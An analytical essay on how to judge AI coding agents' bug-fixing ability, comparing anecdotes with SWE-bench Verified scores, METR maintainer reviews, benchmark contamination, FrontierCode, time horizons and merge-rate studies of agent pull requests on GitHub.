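They use examples like this to propose a rule of thumb that a treatment effect is very probably real if the ratio is above 10 and the probability of a coincidence is below 1%. The rule works best when the condition is stable. Asthma gets better and worse on its own, so a patient who improves after taking a drug might have improved without it.

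They also warn that people tend to report successes and not failures, so the single case probably exaggerates the effect. They then looked for a series of cases and found one in which the kiss worked for 15 of 19 children, which was enough for them to recommend it. The lower-bound calculation that gives 5% for one success in one attempt gives about 58% for 15 in 19.

A software bug is even more stable than a stuck bead, since code does not repair itself, and this weakens the analogy. If the date library's bug had existed for a year and a model fixed it in an hour, the same formula would give a ratio of 17,520. It would give the same number if the bug were a single mistyped letter that any beginner could have corrected. The ratio shows that something done in that hour fixed the bug, which nobody doubted. It doesn't separate the model's contribution from the engineer's or measure how hard the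 bug was.

Generalising from one success is also easier in medicine than in bug fixing, because children's noses are much alike and the next mother will do roughly what the first one did. The next bug may have nothing in common with the last, and the agent may approach it differently.

How impressive a single fix is therefore depends on how other people did when they tried the same problem. The case is strong if the result is easy to check, a weak model would be very unlikely to produce it, and the problem was chosen beforehand and had defeated many capable people. Matplotlib issue #209 comes closer to meeting these conditions than Albert's unnamed bug does.

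Mathematics has better examples. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem that had been the subject of many papers. Bloom had criticised the use of Erdős problems to measure AI progress, but he and Adamczewski describe the solution of this and two other famous problems as a watershed.

Selective reporting cannot explain such a result away. If a weak system had a one-in-a-million chance of solving each problem of this kind, and a company quietly tried it on 200 famous problems, the chance of any success would be only 0.02%. A system with a 1% chance per problem would have an 87% chance of at least one success. A reported success would therefore favour the better system by more than 4,000 to 1, even if the company hid its failures. Hidden attempts make a success weak evidence only when there are enough of them for a weak system to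 get lucky, and for an ordinary bug, a few dozen may be enough.

Even then, the reader learns that the system is not hopeless at famous problems, and little about whether its rate is 1% or 30%.

### The MDASH pilot and other visible denominators

In November 2026, GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source projects, and its parent company Microsoft published the results of a trial of MDASH ("multi-model agentic scanning harness"), a system that searches code for security vulnerabilities. Wolf and Cochran (2026) write in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the trial turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects. A list of those 99 reports would not show how many raw findings they came from.

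According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a specific solution before anyone contacted the maintainers. They spent about two days on each project. By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the reported vulnerabilities and released 14 of the fixes.

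If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the 99 reports were at most 5% of the raw findings. The rest were not necessarily false, since some were duplicates and two days per project may not have been enough to check everything. The model was looking for bugs rather than fixing them, so none of these numbers is a success rate for repairs. But a company could have used one of the 14 released fixes to publish a true story about AI protecting widely used software. Readers could not have learned from that story that there were thousands of findings or that seven researchers were involved.

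Even the maintainers who receive such reports may not know how often the model succeeds. *17 bugs in 10 weeks from AI security scanning*, a developer's account of receiving them, counts 17 real problems among 21 reports. The developer saw only the reports that reached the project, not the scanner's raw output, and had to guess how much someone had filtered them. About four out of five is an impressive record for the scanner and the filter together, but the scanner's own record could be far worse.

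MDASH also searched the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The headline figures in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) are 59 reports and 38 merged fixes. The 59 are the reports sent, so these figures describe what happened after the filtering.

Even when the totals are published, a model's success rate depends on which total is used as the denominator. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 projects by 22 May 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726 real. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports, and 97 fixes had gone into the projects.

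The model was right on 91% of the reviewed candidates, while 0.4% of all candidates had led to fixes. The 91% figure comes closer to measuring the model, though it applies to the other 21,119 candidates only if the reviewed ones were a fair sample. The 0.4% figure mostly reflects how few people were available to check candidates and fix bugs, which is also how Anthropic explains the drop.

The security company Trail of Bits keeps a running count for a similar effort across 70 codebases, with 2,036 potential bugs reported, 1,357 confirmed and 466 fixes merged. The list includes reports that maintainers closed, so anyone who reads about one merged fix can also look up the other reports.

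### Capability and reliability

Albert's engineer had presumably seen the model do something they didn't think it could do. That is a discovery about capability, meaning what the model can do at least some of the time. Reliability is whether the model will do it again, whether it still succeeds when conditions change a little, and whether the user can tell when it is about to fail.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from the average success rate. They used twelve metrics, grouped under four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result. Robustness is whether the agent still works when a tool fails or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is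 how often it does harm and how severe that harm is. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two more dimensions for agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory, which are whether users can recover from the agent's mistakes and whether they can govern it.

The consistency score is very different from a success rate. For each task, Rabanser and his colleagues take the agent's success rate p over five runs and calculate (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails. An agent that succeeds half the time is plainly more capable than one that always fails, but it scores 0, and its user can't predict whether a given run will succeed.

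One study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer service tasks and on general research tasks involving web browsing and files. Accuracy rose a good deal over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of approaching a problem. Newer models' average stated confidence was closer to their actual accuracy, but on the research tasks they were not noticeably better at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones.

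*SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software. On one of its expense tasks, two models reached the same top score of 0.80 in three runs, but one of them could not repeat it. Reporting only each model's best run would have made them look equal.

Rabanser and colleagues' study included no bug-fixing tasks and used only one scaffold for each benchmark. The 15 models it tested did not include GPT-6 Astra or other recent models. Its finding that reliability lags behind capability may therefore understate how reliable programming agents are at the end of 2026, particularly since those agents can catch some of their own mistakes by running tests.

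How much reliability a user needs also depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and his colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular while they were still quite unreliable, because a programmer could review the output before it took effect. An agent that fixes a bug once in five tries may save an engineer who reviews its work an afternoon, provided that the failures are easy to spot. An agent that works through a queue of bugs unsupervised would need to succeed on nearly every try. Albert's engineer was probably reviewing the agent's work, while a forecast that models will take over programming is about agents that work unsupervised.

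## How benchmarks scored the same model, and what the scores miss

Unlike Albert's story, a benchmark has a known number of attempts and a fixed rule for what counts as a success. Several organisations ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on coding benchmarks, so nobody has to guess its success rate from one unnamed bug. But most of these rules have to work without a person reading each patch, so a patch can satisfy them even if no maintainer would accept it.

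### How SWE-bench Verified works

Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from issues that 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed this screening.

In each task, an agent gets the text of the old issue and a copy of the project's code from just before the fix. It can read files, edit them and run programs. When it submits its patch, the benchmark's software runs two sets of tests hidden from the agent. The fail-to-pass tests come from the pull request that originally resolved the issue, and they fail on the old code. The pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass, which catches patches that break something else. An attempt succeeds only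 if every test in both sets passes.

For the date library, a fail-to-pass test would check the weekday for 29 February, and pass-to-pass tests might check dates in ordinary years. The shallow patch could pass all of these tests because it treats 29 February as a special case.

Anthropic published a walk-through of what it called a typical task, done by the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The issue came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. One of the library's tools for sorting data into categories was supposed to have an option for keeping intermediate results, but any program that used the option crashed. The agent looked through the repository and wrote a short script that reproduced the error described in the issue. It then found that the tool did not pass the option to the more general code underneath it, fixed this, and ran the script again to check that the error had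 gone. After 12 steps it submitted the patch, which passed the hidden tests.

This was a much easier kind of problem than matplotlib issue #209. The report included steps to reproduce the bug, and a program can detect a crash, so the agent could recognize its own failures without someone looking at a chart and telling it that the result was still wrong.

Most tasks in the benchmark are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the screeners thought an experienced engineer could finish 39% of the tasks in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. They expected only three of the 500 to take more than four hours. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. A high score therefore shows that an agent can make short, well-described repairs to a few well-known Python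 projects, which is useful but only a small part of an engineer's work.

### What Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored

The 64% in Albert's thread comes from a different test, an internal one that Anthropic built. The model received an open-source codebase and a description of a bug fix or new feature, then worked in a loop with tools but without internet access. According to the June addendum, Anthropic based the tasks on real pull requests, which typically changed three or four files and sometimes as many as twenty. A solution counted only if it passed all the codebase's tests, including hidden tests of the change.

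The addendum gives neither the number of tasks nor a list of them, so outsiders can't repeat the test, check whether its descriptions revealed too much, or estimate how much of the result might be due to chance. If there were 100 tasks, for example, the margin of error on 64% would be about plus or minus nine points.

Anthropic ran both tests on several models in October 2024 and published the results in its *Model Card Addendum* for the upgraded Sonnet and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

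| Model | Anthropic's internal test | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17% | 7.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 38% | 22.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June version | 64% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 74% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | 78% | 49.0% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, and the June version of Sonnet does clearly better than Opus on each. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 167 tasks, up from 111 for Opus. These results support Albert's claim much better than his anecdote does, because they include failures as well as successes and compare the new model with the one his colleagues had been using.

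The June version scored much higher on the internal test than on SWE-bench Verified. Out of twenty bugs, it would fix about 13 at its internal-test rate and about seven at its SWE-bench Verified rate. Yet the internal test seems to require larger changes. Anthropic's descriptions may have been clearer than ordinary issues, or its hidden tests less strict, but it is impossible to tell without seeing the tasks. To predict results on their own bugs, an engineer would have to know which test those bugs resembled.

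OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) took its tasks from Upwork, a site where companies hire freelancers, and counted the money a model would have earned. Its tests operate the finished application much as a user would, so they depend less on how a programmer wrote the fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the models OpenAI tested, and the result is credible because OpenAI had no reason to flatter a competitor. The model solved only 26.2% of the coding jobs in the public part of the benchmark, but scored 44.9% on tasks where it only had to choose between freelancers' proposals. OpenAI published these results in February 2025, so they probably concern the October version.

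### How much of the score belongs to the scaffold

Anthropic compared models on SWE-bench Verified using the same scaffold for each, made up of a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It had optimised this scaffold for the October version of Sonnet, but that version scored higher with other scaffolds. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) pointed out that on 28 December 2024 it ranked third on the public leaderboard with OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, and ninth with Anthropic's own.

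The same model's score can vary widely with the scaffold. OpenAI noted that on an easier version of SWE-bench, the older model GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. Brand and Denain got 33% from DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold.

How Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares with GPT-4o, its main rival, depends on the scaffold. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified in the best scaffold OpenAI tried and 23% in another. Anthropic reported almost exactly the higher score for the June version of Sonnet, which was therefore either level with GPT-4o or about ten points ahead. Albert might still have been right about his colleagues, who were presumably comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the Claude models they already used.

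The same model can also score higher years later. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, testing environments and usage limits in February 2026, and the models it retested did significantly better, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A low score from an old scaffold is therefore weak evidence that a model could not do the task.

### Whether maintainers would merge the patches that pass

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a study of how often projects would accept patches that pass the benchmark. METR had four active maintainers review 296 AI-written patches. Two were from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and five models, from the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

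The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub and accepted them or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch, though they could sometimes have guessed. It also mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary.

METR used that 68% to adjust for the noise. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, the adjusted figure is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automated scores on average, compared with 35 points without it. Even allowing for noise, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed all the tests. Some maintainers may have approved an old fix because they recognised it from their own project, in which case the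 68% is too high and the real gap is a little smaller.

METR sorted the rejections by main reason. Some patches did not properly resolve the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were too long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed at their basic purpose. Many more of Claude Opus 4's patches fell short only on code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on that. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

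These reasons affect what a refusal shows about the model's ability. A patch that leaves the bug in place is a failed fix that the tests missed, but clumsy code may still fix the cause of the bug, and an engineer who only needs a working program could use it.

The study contains 30 passing patches from the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 32% of the 95 tasks. That is close to the 33.4% Anthropic reported, so the automated score seems sound as a measure of how often patches pass the tests. But 30 patches are too few to estimate precisely what share maintainers would merge. If they accepted half, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way.

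The agents had only one try and no chance to revise. A human contributor whose patch ignores a naming rule usually hears about it from a maintainer and fixes it in a few minutes, and an agent might well do the same. METR therefore says that it is not claiming a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, and that better prompting might solve many of the quality problems. The matplotlib fix was at a similar stage after 50 minutes, when the chart was right but the code was not ready to submit. (Contributors to live projects can revise their pull requests, so merge rates there measure something else.)

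METR made the review more lenient by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests, even though many projects require contributors to include tests. The maintainers had no access to the projects' automatic checks. The gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest, but only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so that figure may partly reflect one maintainer's taste.

METR also found that merge rates had improved about 10 points a year more slowly than automated scores. It considers this weak evidence, because the difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when only the leading models are included. There is much stronger evidence that the gap exists than that it is growing.

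### Tests that reject correct fixes

Automated scores can also be too low. Developers write tests for a pull request to check their own fix, and have no reason to allow for every other correct fix.

In an example OpenAI gave from the original SWE-bench, a user had reported that scikit-learn ignored an option called "copy" in one of its functions. The developers decided to retire the option and show users a warning. The hidden test required the exact wording of that warning, but the issue never mentioned a warning, and the developers had settled the wording in a discussion the agent could not read. An agent that made the option work, which is a reasonable reading of the issue, would have failed.

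The screeners flagged 61% of the tasks they examined for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38% for unclear descriptions, and OpenAI discarded 68% in all. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The new benchmark's tasks were somewhat easier, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original understated what models could do.

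The number of faulty tasks that got through the screening is disputed. In June 2025 Brand and Denain were confident that between 5% and 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. They examined by hand 40 of the tasks that none of the five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 invalid. If that rate held for all the unsolved tasks, about 6% of the benchmark would be faulty. If it also held for tasks that only one or two agents had solved, the figure would be 10%.

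*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. By their count, at least 16% of the whole benchmark is seriously faulty.

Some of the faulty tests require details that a correct patch doesn't need. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the test file imports a function called get_annotation, which the original developer had created as part of the fix. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working patch that calls the function something else fails before the tests start. Other tests check for fixes that the agent wasn't asked to make. The original pull request for one task in the mathematics library SymPy had resolved three issues,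 and the tests check all three, but the agent sees only one.

OpenAI's higher figure is probably more accurate. Brand and Denain started from tasks that no leading agent could solve, so their main sample would have missed any unfair task that an agent passed by luck or by remembering the original fix. OpenAI looked at a wider range of difficult tasks and had more people check each one. It also sells models that lose points on the tasks it criticised, which is a reason for some caution, but it published examples that anyone can check. Epoch AI, which has no model of its own, now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though its page still gives the older 5–10% estimate.

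The faulty tasks make little difference to how capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears. Even if the June version failed all 82, leaving them out would raise its score only from 33.4% to 40%. They matter more for newer models, because the best published score had reached 80.9% by February 2026. If no model could pass the 82 tasks fairly, the highest score a model could fairly earn would be about 84%, and the last few points of progress would be hard to interpret.

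METR checked for the same problem in its own study by having maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR did not choose these patches at random, and they were not limited to the difficult tasks that OpenAI audited, so both results can be right. Most failures on the benchmark are probably real, but the test is often at fault in tasks that a strong model keeps failing.

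The surrounding software can cause failures too. Anthropic inspected its failed runs and found cases where the model had behaved correctly but the environment was set up badly. Anthropic's scaffold also gave the model no way to view saved images, which made matplotlib tasks especially hard to debug. An engineer working with the model could have described a chart to it, as Shambaugh did.

### Answers the model has seen before

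All SWE-bench Verified tasks come from public projects, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The risk that a model is recalling a fix from its training data is therefore much greater than with a single recent bug. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when its tasks or solutions are in a model's training data.

OpenAI tested whether models had memorized benchmark tasks by having GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce some original fixes or task descriptions in detail. Claude Opus 4.5 named the exact file and function from one fix to the astronomy library Astropy and quoted a comment from it word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the text and patch of a Django task from little more than its ID number.

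This doesn't prove that the models recalled the answers during ordinary runs, but one of OpenAI's results suggests that it happens. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible to solve fairly. One of them required a new setting called edit_only, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model correctly noted that the setting was probably added around Django 4.1. It passed the unfair test because it remembered the setting.

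OpenAI's questioning did not include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it is unknown how much of the model's 33.4% came from memory. The fixes could have been in its training data, which ran to April 2024, because the benchmark's tasks were all public by October 2023. The October 2024 version had the same cutoff date, so newly published fixes can't explain its improvement of nearly 16 points, although it might have memorized the old ones better.

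OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Within eight months the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

If agents always failed the broken tasks, no agent could have scored much above 70%. The 80.3% score implies that agents pass some of them. OpenAI found one way this can happen, which is that some tests cover so little of the requested change that an incomplete patch passes. Engineers picked this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. A score can therefore give too much credit on some tasks and too little on others, and these errors needn't cancel out.

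### FrontierCode and the maintainer's standard

One response to METR's findings is to build the maintainer's judgment into the benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria, which cover correctness, the quality of the contributor's tests, style and whether the patch stays within the scope of the task. Some criteria are blocking, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed any of them.

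Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released on 27 October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug in both places where it occurs when the prompt mentions only one. The prompts leave out much of what a maintainer would expect a contributor to infer from the existing code.

An attempt scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total across all the criteria, which can be less than 100%. The average score can therefore be lower than the share of attempts that meet every blocking criterion, but not higher, so it is not a merge rate.

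Cognition ran the same models on version 2.0 and on the earlier version 1.1, with each model at its best setting.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost on the newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |

On the benchmark, as in METR's maintainer reviews, the agent can't revise its finished patch in response to comments, so an expert who reviews and corrects an agent's work should get better results than these.

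The table also shows that comparing models on a benchmark where they score similarly can be misleading. Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon by only about seven points on version 1.1, but by 19 points on version 2.0. Both sets of tasks are meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change, but the stricter tasks in version 2.0 show differences between the models that the easier ones did not.

Cognition has a commercial interest in this area, and its claim to measure what maintainers want depends on the judgment of the developers it chose. But those developers are judging work on projects they maintain, and their criteria address the faults that METR's reviewers found in patches that had passed their tests. FrontierCode 2.0 is a better guide than SWE-bench Verified to how often an agent's first patch would be good enough to merge. It is much less useful for judging Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which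 was already two years old when the benchmark appeared.

### How long a task a model can finish

Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare, and they stop being informative once models solve nearly everything. METR uses time horizons instead. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time.

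METR estimates an agent's time horizon by timing skilled people on a range of tasks, running the agent on the same tasks and fitting a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b is how sharply the agent's chances fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent's chance of success is one half.

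METR applied the method to the patches in its maintainer study, using the screeners' estimates of how long each SWE-bench task would take. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's June version had a horizon of four minutes by the automated tests and two minutes by the maintainers' decisions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were about 50 minutes and eight minutes. Most SWE-bench tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extend the curves beyond the data and warns that the estimates are unstable. The two-minute figure is too rough to take literally, but it suggests that a typical bug from the benchmark was difficult for the model in Albert's story.

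The choice of tasks also affects the measured time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 31 minutes on SWE-bench's automated tests and 60 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. GPT-4o's horizon on METR's tasks was about five or six minutes.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work alone or how long it takes to finish. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours always solved a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The people in the comparison were skilled but new to the code, so a maintainer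 with years of experience might need much less time.

In January 2026 METR estimated that the time horizons of leading models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. By the spring its tasks were too short to measure the best models well, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. If a bug takes an engineer an hour to fix and a good test can confirm the fix, a leading agent at the end of 2026 should therefore usually succeed. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements for METR. It added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and found that certain abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

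The speed of improvement is better established than the exact length of the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were off by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

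Models do less well when no automatic test can settle the result. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Fixing a bug falls between these tasks and METR's coding tasks, because a test can show that the weekday is now correct but not whether the maintainers will want to maintain the new code.

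Companies' records of their own work suggest a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons derived from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal tasks. At a success rate of 80%, the chart's horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the chart horizons from an index of other benchmark scores, so some of the difference may come from that conversion. The tasks also differ. METR writes its main tasks to be clear and self-contained, while an employee's request may depend on conversations and code the agent has never seen.

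## What happens to AI-written fixes in real projects

A benchmark run ends when the agent submits its patch. In a live project, a maintainer still has to want the change, find time to review it and agree to maintain it. Coding agents have opened so many pull requests on GitHub since the start of 2025 that researchers can measure how often maintainers accept them.

### The AIDev dataset

Most of this research uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests written by coding agents. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) describes searching GitHub for the traces each agent leaves. Cognition's Devin opens pull requests from its own account. OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor work on branches (separate lines of changes to a project's code) whose names begin with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/". Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as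 co-author.

The search covered work from 24 December 2024 onwards. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) extended it to 1 August 2025, bringing the collection to 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. Many of the later studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's public bookmarks). Codex wrote 65% of that subset and Claude Code just over 1%, so an average over all five agents mostly reflects Codex.

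These studies don't count AI help that leaves no trace. A programmer who pastes a model's answer from a chat window, as Albert's engineer may have done, looks like one who used no AI, and so does one who renames the branch or deletes the co-author line. The "human" pull requests in these studies are those with no marker of AI use, so some of them probably contain AI-written code.

Attempts that nobody submitted are missing too, so AIDev doesn't show how many patches people threw away first.

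### Merge rates by agent and task

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that projects had merged 71% of the pull requests in the subset. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) found that projects had merged 65% of the 8,106 that count as fixes.

| Agent | All pull requests merged | Fixes merged | Documentation changes merged |
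|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 82% | 92% |
| Cursor | 65% | 68% | 74% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 57% | 75% |
| Devin | 54% | 43% | 71% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 42% | 61% |
| All five | 71% | 65% | 84% |

Every agent had its documentation changes merged more often than its fixes. The overall gap was 19 points, partly because Codex wrote a larger share of the documentation changes than of the fixes. If the five agents had written documentation in the same proportions as fixes, about 80% of the documentation changes would have been merged, which still leaves a gap of 15 points. A likely reason for the remaining gap is that a clumsy sentence in a manual doesn't break anyone's program, so a maintainer can approve it quickly. Performance improvements had the lowest merge rate, at 55%.

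These rates count pull requests as unmerged if they were still open, which affects some comparisons. Copilot and Devin appear to have equal merge rates for fixes, but 22% of Copilot's fixes were still open when data collection ended, against 3% of Devin's. Among closed fixes, projects merged 54% of Copilot's and 44% of Devin's.

Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, found no review comments on 90.6% of the pull requests in the subset, and none on 98.2% of those from Codex. Maintainers can read code carefully without commenting on it, but the record doesn't show how often they did.

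### Why fixes stay unmerged

Of the 8,106 fixes, 2,113 were closed without being merged. Alam and colleagues read 326 of these and assigned each a main reason it wasn't merged. Their twelve reasons fall into five groups.

| What happened | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The code was at fault (failed tests, a wrong or incomplete fix, a failed build or deployment) | 126 | 39% |
| The project no longer needed the fix (another pull request had solved the problem, or the issue was obsolete or low priority) | 98 | 30% |
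| The review never started or stalled, or nobody gave a reason | 76 | 23% |
| Maintainers reviewed the fix and decided against it | 16 | 5% |
| Other | 10 | 3% |

If the sample is typical, about 820 of the closed fixes had faulty code, or 10% of all the fixes that agents submitted. The true share must be higher, since some of the unreviewed patches and some of the merged ones were probably wrong too. But the 35% of fixes that projects hadn't merged includes many that no one had found fault with, so it isn't the agents' failure rate.

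Duplication is the most common reason, at 72 of the 326, but it is little evidence about ability because the agent's patch may have been as good as the one the project chose. Ehsani and colleagues quote a maintainer who closed a pull request because another one combined all the related changes, so some "rejected" code may have entered the project through another pull request.

Fixes that closed because of inactivity are just as hard to interpret. Devin accounted for 27 of the 30. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in its own sample, Devin often closed its pull requests itself after seven days without activity. A good fix can therefore be recorded as a rejection because a volunteer was away for a week.

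Ehsani and colleagues classified 562 rejections across all kinds of tasks and found that lack of engagement was even more common. Nobody had meaningfully engaged with 228 of them, 142 were duplicates, and 133 had faulty or incomplete code. The two studies drew their samples differently, but in both, faulty code explains well under half of the rejections.

Project policy hardly appears in either list, but it may matter more than the counts suggest. A ban on AI-written code may deter contributors from submitting any, and maintainers who enforce a ban may not explain why they rejected a patch. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarizes research finding that 78% of the AI policies examined allow AI-assisted contributions, but 51% require contributors to disclose the help and 74% require a person to be involved. A working patch can break such rules, as de Icaza's did at Godot.

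### Whether merged changes need repair

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones from the same popular projects to see how well merged changes hold up. The sample included all kinds of changes, so the results are not specific to bug fixes.

For each merge, the researchers looked for a later fix that the project merged within 30 days and that changed at least one of the same files. About 23% of the agents' merges had such a candidate, but people often edit busy files for unrelated reasons. Two of the researchers therefore judged a sample by hand, and a language model sorted the remaining candidates into those that repaired the original change and those that didn't. The researchers checked a sample of the repairs it identified and agreed with 90% of them. By this stricter standard, 4.5% of the agents'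 merges needed a repair within 30 days.

For a fair comparison, agents and people were compared over the same period, which left 2,012 agent merges and 4,063 human ones. Of these, 3.68% of the agents' changes and 2.34% of the human ones needed a repair, a difference of about 13 repairs per 1,000 merges. When changes were compared within each project, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Because repairs are rare, this means the agents' changes were about 1.6 times as likely to need one.

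The method misses repairs in other files and repairs that took longer than a month, so the real rates are probably higher for both groups.

The agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the 263 repairs to agents' work, people opened 27.4%, and other agents opened the rest. The study identifies who opened each repair but not who found the fault, so these figures don't show whether agents notice and correct their own mistakes. If a developer saw a crash and told Codex to fix the change it made last week, the repair would still count as opened by Codex.

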